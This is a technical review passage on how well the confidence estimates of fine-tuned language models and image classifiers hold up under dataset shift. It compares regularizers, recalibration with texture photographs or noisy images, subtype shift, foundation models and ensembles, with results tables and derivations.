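Recent work on calibration in text mostly concerns larger language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers usually fine-tune them with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some layers. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the letter of its chosen answer.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then tested it on three others. ARC-Challenge contains harder questions from the same exams, SciQ covers science more broadly, and CommonsenseQA asks about everyday situations. They also fine-tuned it on ARC-Challenge and SciQ directly, which shows how much of the error comes from the shift. The first two numerical columns describe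 ordinary fine-tuning, and all values are percentages:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, IB-EDL | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 92.81 | 6.54 | 3.83 | 2.53 | 1.67 |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 92.43 | 6.72 | 4.98 | 3.17 | 2.50 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 79.81 | 18.25 | 18.69 | 11.14 | 9.25 |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 72.07 | 25.42 | 21.82 | 16.05 | 12.48 |
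| SciQ | SciQ | 93.40 | 6.42 | 3.16 | 2.31 | 2.19 |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 81.31 | 17.24 | 15.23 | 3.98 | 3.60 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the shift itself had little effect on calibration. The model's ECE on ARC-Challenge was about 18% after training on ARC-Easy and about 17% after training on ARC-Challenge. Calibration depended instead on how hard the questions were. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is between 97% and 99% on all four sets, while accuracy ranges from 72% to 93%.

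The shift has a larger effect on methods that try to correct this. On ARC-Challenge, IB-EDL, a 2025 form of evidential learning, had an ECE of 4.0% when trained on the same dataset and 11.1% when trained on ARC-Easy. The ECE of Xie and colleagues' EUA-Cal rose from 3.6% to 9.3%. EUA-Cal was still the best-calibrated method on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA after transfer, though it lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points.

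EUA-Cal is based on the observation that calibration is best early in fine-tuning. On SciQ, further training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but also raised its ECE from 2.8% to 6.3%. Guo and colleagues described a similar pattern in image classifiers in 2017. EUA-Cal keeps a copy of the early model and penalizes the model in training when its predictions drift from the copy's. A second penalty pulls the trained model's predictions toward probabilities based on how close a question's features are to the average features of each answer class in the early model.

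Xie and colleagues did not include Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, because both need several passes per question. The closest method they compared was a single model trained to imitate two others. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge after transfer was 16.6%, slightly better than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares Bayesian methods for fine-tuned language models on questions from the same source as the training data. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary model and Monte Carlo dropout both had an ECE of 0.200. Laplace reached 0.183, an ensemble 0.147 and temperature scaling 0.064. The ensemble helped somewhat more than it had with DistilBERT, but temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, helped far more. Its advantage might shrink on questions from a different source, as it did in the image benchmarks.

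*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests how well a model fine-tuned on elementary science questions transfers to ARC and then to four more distant subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health). Ordinary fine-tuning gave 77.7% accuracy on the original questions but only 37% to 48% in the four distant subjects. The proposed method, which learns a distribution over the LoRA correction, was more accurate on the original questions (81.6%) and in computer science (46.3% against 42.0%), but less accurate in engineering (37.5% against 41.2%).

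Differences of this size in the distant subjects may be noise. In the same comparison, temperature scaling has an accuracy of 44.4% in engineering, 3.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling never changes which answer the model ranks first, so the two figures must come from different training runs.

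## Hospitals, scanners and camera sites

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with natural shifts to compare five training methods and ten recalibration methods. For single networks, the most reliable correction was to add some photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for recalibration.

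| Task | Classes | Training images from | Shifted test images from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | one model of scanner | five other scanners, and another image type from the first |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 5 | the United States | France and India, some taken with phone cameras |
| Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | 2 | the CheXpert collection | the MIMIC-CXR collection |
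| Tissue slides (CameLyon) | 2 | three hospitals | two hospitals whose staining differs |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam) | 182 | some camera sites | other sites |
| Living17 | 17 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Entity30 | 30 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings |

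In four of these tasks (retinal photographs, chest X-rays, iWildCam and DomainNet) the class frequencies change as well, so they include label shift.

Six architectures, including ResNets, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, started from random weights on every task. Four more networks on every task, and a fifth on the medical tasks, started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on a very large general dataset. Each network had five training options, giving 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

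### Two regularizers together

The training options were the ordinary loss, label smoothing, entropy regularization, the last two combined, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.

Entropy regularization lowers the loss when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Combined with label smoothing, it makes the loss for one image

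$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k, \qquad q_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Roschewitz and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ on every task. They deliberately did not tune these strengths for each task, because an engineer would not have the shifted images to tune on.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the confidence at which the loss on a training image is lowest. For the 17 classes of Living17 it is:

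| Training option | Confidence with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1 |
| Entropy regularization | 0.999 |
| Label smoothing | 0.953 |
| Both | 0.912 |

Entropy regularization does almost nothing here by itself. The ordinary loss keeps falling steeply as the confidence approaches 1, and a penalty of this strength balances it only at 0.999. The smoothed loss is nearly flat around its minimum at 0.953, so the same penalty can move the confidence by another four points. (The calculation assumes a network that fits its training labels perfectly. Where the labels are genuinely uncertain, entropy regularization does more.)

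The experiments fit this arithmetic. Without recalibration, the networks trained with both regularizers had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE under shift was about half that of networks trained the ordinary way. Neither regularizer alone was as consistent, and accuracy was similar for all five options.

The advantage disappeared after recalibration, when no training option consistently beat the ordinary loss. The regularizers therefore matter mainly to people who use a network's probabilities without recalibrating them.

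### Why texture photographs make a temperature more cautious

Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated with temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two, and a newer energy-based method. They fitted each method once on in-distribution images alone and once on the same images plus texture photographs.

A texture photograph belongs to none of the classes, so its label gives every class the probability $1/K$. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$ with average $\bar z$, the loss on that photograph at temperature $T$ is

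$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T} - \frac{\bar z}{T}.$$

The derivative of the loss on a texture photograph with respect to $1/T$ is $\sum_k p_k z_k - \bar z$. The softmax gives larger logits more weight, so this difference is never negative, and raising the temperature lowers the loss. The loss on in-distribution images limits this increase, so the fitted temperature is a compromise between the two.

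The two-class network from the earlier example has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 on clean images, and a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.70 on blurred ones. Suppose the calibration set also has 10 texture photographs for every 100 clean images, and the network's confidence on these is 0.95 too.

| Temperature fitted on | Temperature | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, blurred |
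|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Clean images | 1.34 | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| Clean images and textures | 1.60 | −0.04 | +0.08 |

The textures make calibration somewhat worse on clean images and better on blurred ones. The size of both effects depends on how confident the network is on the textures. If its confidence were 0.70 instead of 0.95, the fitted temperature would be only 1.37. The method works to the extent that a network is overconfident on images it has no basis for classifying. Hein and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that was overconfident in this way.

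On single networks, texture photographs lowered calibration error under shift for every task, recalibrator and training loss. The textures did not have to resemble the task's images, since they helped on mammograms as well as on the animal photographs of Living17, which they resemble much more closely.

The best number of textures varied between tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues chose a tenth of the size of the calibration set, which gave a good trade-off for most tasks and recalibrators. They judged the trade-off partly by results on shifted images, so this number may work slightly better on these eight tasks than on new ones.

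### Methods built for shift

The energy-based recalibrator is more elaborate than temperature scaling because it sets a separate temperature for each image. It computes the image's energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, from the logits $z_k$, then chooses the temperature by comparing that energy with the energies of correctly classified calibration images and with those of misclassified and texture images. It outperformed many other recalibrators on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

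It had also been the only recalibrator to use texture photographs. When temperature scaling used them too, it performed at least as well and was the most consistent across tasks. A statistical test over all pairs of task and architecture showed a significant difference between recalibrators that used textures and those that didn't, but no significant difference among those that did. The earlier advantage probably came from the extra images.

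Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from those of familiar images. Adding it to the other recalibrators improved calibration a lot on mammograms and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. On the tissue slides, it made calibration worse with some recalibrators.

Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on in-distribution data. This happened on Living17, Entity30, the retinal photographs, the chest X-rays and the tissue slides. The trade-off is expected from the two-class example, because a single temperature cannot be right for both clean and blurred images. A hospital that expects to keep its scanner for years would therefore do better to leave the textures out.

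### Fitting the correction on damaged images

Before the work with texture photographs, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, tried to make recalibration more cautious by adding random noise to the calibration images and keeping the labels unchanged. They used ten noise levels, spaced so that accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal value to random guessing. They then tested on changes absent from the calibration set, such as rotation, zoom, blur and fog.

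The table averages their ECE values over four networks on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet:

| Recalibration | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 0.113 |
| Temperature scaling, clean images | 0.159 | 0.075 |
| Temperature scaling, noisy images | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| Isotonic regression, clean images | 0.175 | 0.139 |
| Isotonic regression, noisy images | 0.077 | 0.049 |

Tomani and colleagues' approach of fitting on noisy images improved calibration on average, but not for every architecture, contrary to what they write. For VGG19 on ImageNet, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.045 when fitted on clean images and 0.093 when fitted on noisy ones.

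When fitted on noisy images, temperature scaling left the model about as badly calibrated on clean images as no recalibration, while isotonic regression remained competitive. Isotonic regression fits a whole curve, so it can lower the middling confidences that corrupted images tend to get while barely changing the highest ones. Unlike temperature scaling, this version of isotonic regression can change the predicted class, though accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same.

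In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid using a single compromise temperature. They pixelated the calibration images at five strengths and fitted a separate temperature for each strength and for the clean images. Their method computes the network's mean confidence on a batch of new images, then uses the temperature from the calibration set whose mean confidence is closest. It needs only about 100 new images and no labels for them.

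With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, matching by mean confidence gave an ECE of 10.7% on the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 16.1% for ordinary temperature scaling and 22.3% without recalibration. Fitting a single temperature on all six calibration sets lowered the ECE only to 15.9%. On ImageNet-V2, where the shift is milder, matching did only slightly better than ordinary temperature scaling, with an ECE of 4.4% compared with 4.8%.

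The results were worse when the networks had already adapted to the new domain during training. On Office-Home, which has twelve shifts between art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, matching had an average ECE of 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling.

Matching relies on the assumption that sets of images with the same mean confidence have the same accuracy, whatever lowered the confidence. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove a related condition for covariate shift. Calibration on the old data carries over to the new data exactly when the average true probability of the predicted class at each confidence level is the same in both. The model that gave clear and foggy images the same confidence fails this condition when the share of foggy images changes.

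Dong and colleagues build a training loss from the condition, using unlabeled images from the new domain. A LeNet trained on two sets of handwritten digits had an ECE of 61.9% on house numbers. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 61.3%, while their loss reduced it to 21.5%. The network must be retrained for each new domain, and the proof does not cover label shift, such as when a disease is more common at the new hospital.

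### Subtypes that were missing from training

Living17 and Entity30 contain a shift that leaves the images looking normal. A network learns to recognize dogs from some breeds and then has to recognize other breeds as dogs. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied this case on five data sets with networks trained from scratch. These are the results for a ResNet-50, all in percent:

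| Data set | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | ECE, unseen | ECE, unseen, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 broad classes | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Living17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Nonliving26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 26.5 | 18.7 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 19.3 | 8.3 |

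On unseen subtypes in Living17, accuracy fell by 32 points and confidence by 9. To test whether confidence would fall as little under any equal loss of accuracy, Su and colleagues corrupted images of seen subtypes with the ImageNet-C programs, interpolating between severities until the corruption reduced accuracy by the same amount. Averaged over the four data sets, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. Corruption lowered confidence more on every data set.

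This undermines the matching method of Salvador and colleagues. A batch of unseen breeds has about the same mean confidence as mildly pixelated images but the accuracy of strongly pixelated ones, so the method would choose a temperature that is too low. They did not test it on this kind of shift.

Detecting the unfamiliar subtypes did not work well either. Su and colleagues set a confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of images from seen subtypes, but it caught only 12–16% of images from unseen ones, and 6% on iNaturalist. Detection based on distance in feature space did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on the broad label learns to treat all subtypes of a class alike because the task rewards it for doing so.

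Among the 25 broad ImageNet classes, those with more subtypes in the training data were less overconfident on unseen subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82. Dogs, with 117 subtypes, stayed calibrated. An experiment by Su and colleagues supports a causal link. They kept the number of training images per class fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four, and the increase in ECE from seen to unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. For a hospital, the analogous step would be to collect the same number of scans from more scanners, but none of these studies tested that.

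### Starting from a foundation model

In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever recalibrator the foundation models used. The networks trained from scratch were a strong baseline because they used the energy-based recalibrator with textures. The advantage was larger in the Brier score, which also reflects the foundation models' better accuracy. Temperature scaling with textures improved the foundation models further, and on six of the eight tasks it gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration.

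Size does not explain the advantage. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT-B that started from DINOv2 weights was better calibrated than one trained from scratch. Because both have the same architecture, this comparison is more direct evidence for pretraining than Hekler and colleagues had.

On the photographic tasks, however, the pretraining data may well have included the held-out subtypes and drawing styles, in which case the test data were partly familiar to these networks. Su and colleagues avoided this problem on their largest data set by pretraining on the standard ImageNet classes, which do not include its unseen subtypes. Most of the miscalibration remained, with ECE rising by 12.8 points from seen to unseen subtypes instead of 19.2. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did without pretraining, but confidence fell by 14.5 points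 instead of 11.2.

### The dispute over ensembles

Ensembles had the best record in the 2019 benchmark and on the WILDS photographs. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue that averaging does not calibrate networks as such. It lowers their confidence, which helps if they were overconfident. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 and tested them on images from the same source:

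| Networks | Accuracy, % | ECE, % | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with temperature scaling | 70.8 | 2.1 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, with temperature scaling after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.303 |

Averaging well-calibrated networks multiplied the ECE by six. The scaled networks had a mean confidence of about 71%. Their ensemble had an accuracy of 78% and, if it was underconfident in every bin, a mean confidence of about 65%. In that case, more than half of the gap between the ensemble's accuracy and confidence came from the gain in accuracy, and the rest came from the loss of confidence.

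The two effects have the same source. Let $V$ be the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes, and measure a prediction's uncertainty by $U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Averaging changes both the Brier score and the uncertainty by exactly this variance:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{ensemble}} = \overline{\text{Brier}} - V, \qquad U_{\text{ensemble}} = \overline{U} + V,$$

where the bars denote the average over members. A model that is calibrated for every class has equal Brier score and uncertainty on average. If all the members are calibrated in this sense, the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds its Brier score by $2V$, so it is underconfident whenever its members disagree. Rahaman and Thiery prove this for two classes.

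*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reaches a similar result for the predicted class. Averaging predictions never raises confidence above the members' average, so an ensemble of calibrated members is, on average, no more confident than its members are accurate. If the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, it must therefore be underconfident.

The effect also appears outside image classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes El Niño forecasting ensembles that were underconfident until temperature scaling corrected them.

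Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) instead describes applying one shared temperature to every member before averaging, chosen so that the average is calibrated. The order can affect the predicted class as well as the confidence. For example, if one network gives the first of two classes 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55, which favors the first class. If calibrating the networks separately lowers the 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged, the average is 0.45, which favors the second class.

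Roschewitz and colleagues formed ensembles of three networks drawn at random from those they had trained. On shifted images, fitting a temperature for each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE than fitting a single temperature after averaging. On in-distribution images, fitting it after averaging was better on five of the eight tasks, in agreement with Rahaman and Thiery.

Underconfidence gives a model a margin against the overconfidence that shift causes. This margin helped the newer ImageNet models and would explain both results here. Averaging calibrated members leaves an ensemble underconfident, and fitting a temperature afterwards removes the margin. As with the ImageNet models, removing it worsens calibration once shift has made accuracy fall further than confidence by more than half the margin, and natural shifts are often that severe.

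Rahaman and Thiery tested one shift, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images. A temperature fitted after averaging lowered the ensemble's ECE on the noisy images from 15.1% to 1.7%. They had trained the networks on only 1,000 images with Mixup, which had already made them underconfident. The ensemble's ECE was about 14% on clean images and 15% on noisy ones, so its confidence had fallen about as much as its accuracy. The noise caused almost no overconfidence to offset the ensemble's underconfidence, so that underconfidence only worsened its calibration.

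The same reasoning explains why fitting the temperature on texture photographs helped single networks but often harmed ensembles. Under shift, it raised the ensembles' ECE on the retinal photographs, the mammograms and the tissue slides, and it did even more harm on in-distribution data. Averaging and a texture-fitted temperature each lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far. This explanation is an inference from the ECE values.

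Abe and colleagues question whether an ensemble offers anything that a better single network does not. The usual explanation for ensembles' success is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. The researchers tested this explanation on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using corrupted images and newly collected photographs as the shifted data.

The ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted images, but they were also individually less certain there. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical on familiar and shifted data. Shift therefore raises disagreement only through the individual networks' own uncertainty.

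They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one much wider WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier score and improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Across the whole collection, ensembles performed under shift as one would expect of single networks with the same results on ordinary test data.

Abe and colleagues' evidence is stronger for accuracy and the Brier score than for ECE, because in their collection a network's ECE on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its ECE under shift. A wider network isn't a safe substitute for an ensemble when calibration is the goal, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues. That study compared ensembles with their own members, not with single networks of equal accuracy, so it doesn't test Abe and colleagues' claim. Its best results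 overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, calibrating each with ordinary temperature scaling and no textures, and then averaging their predictions.
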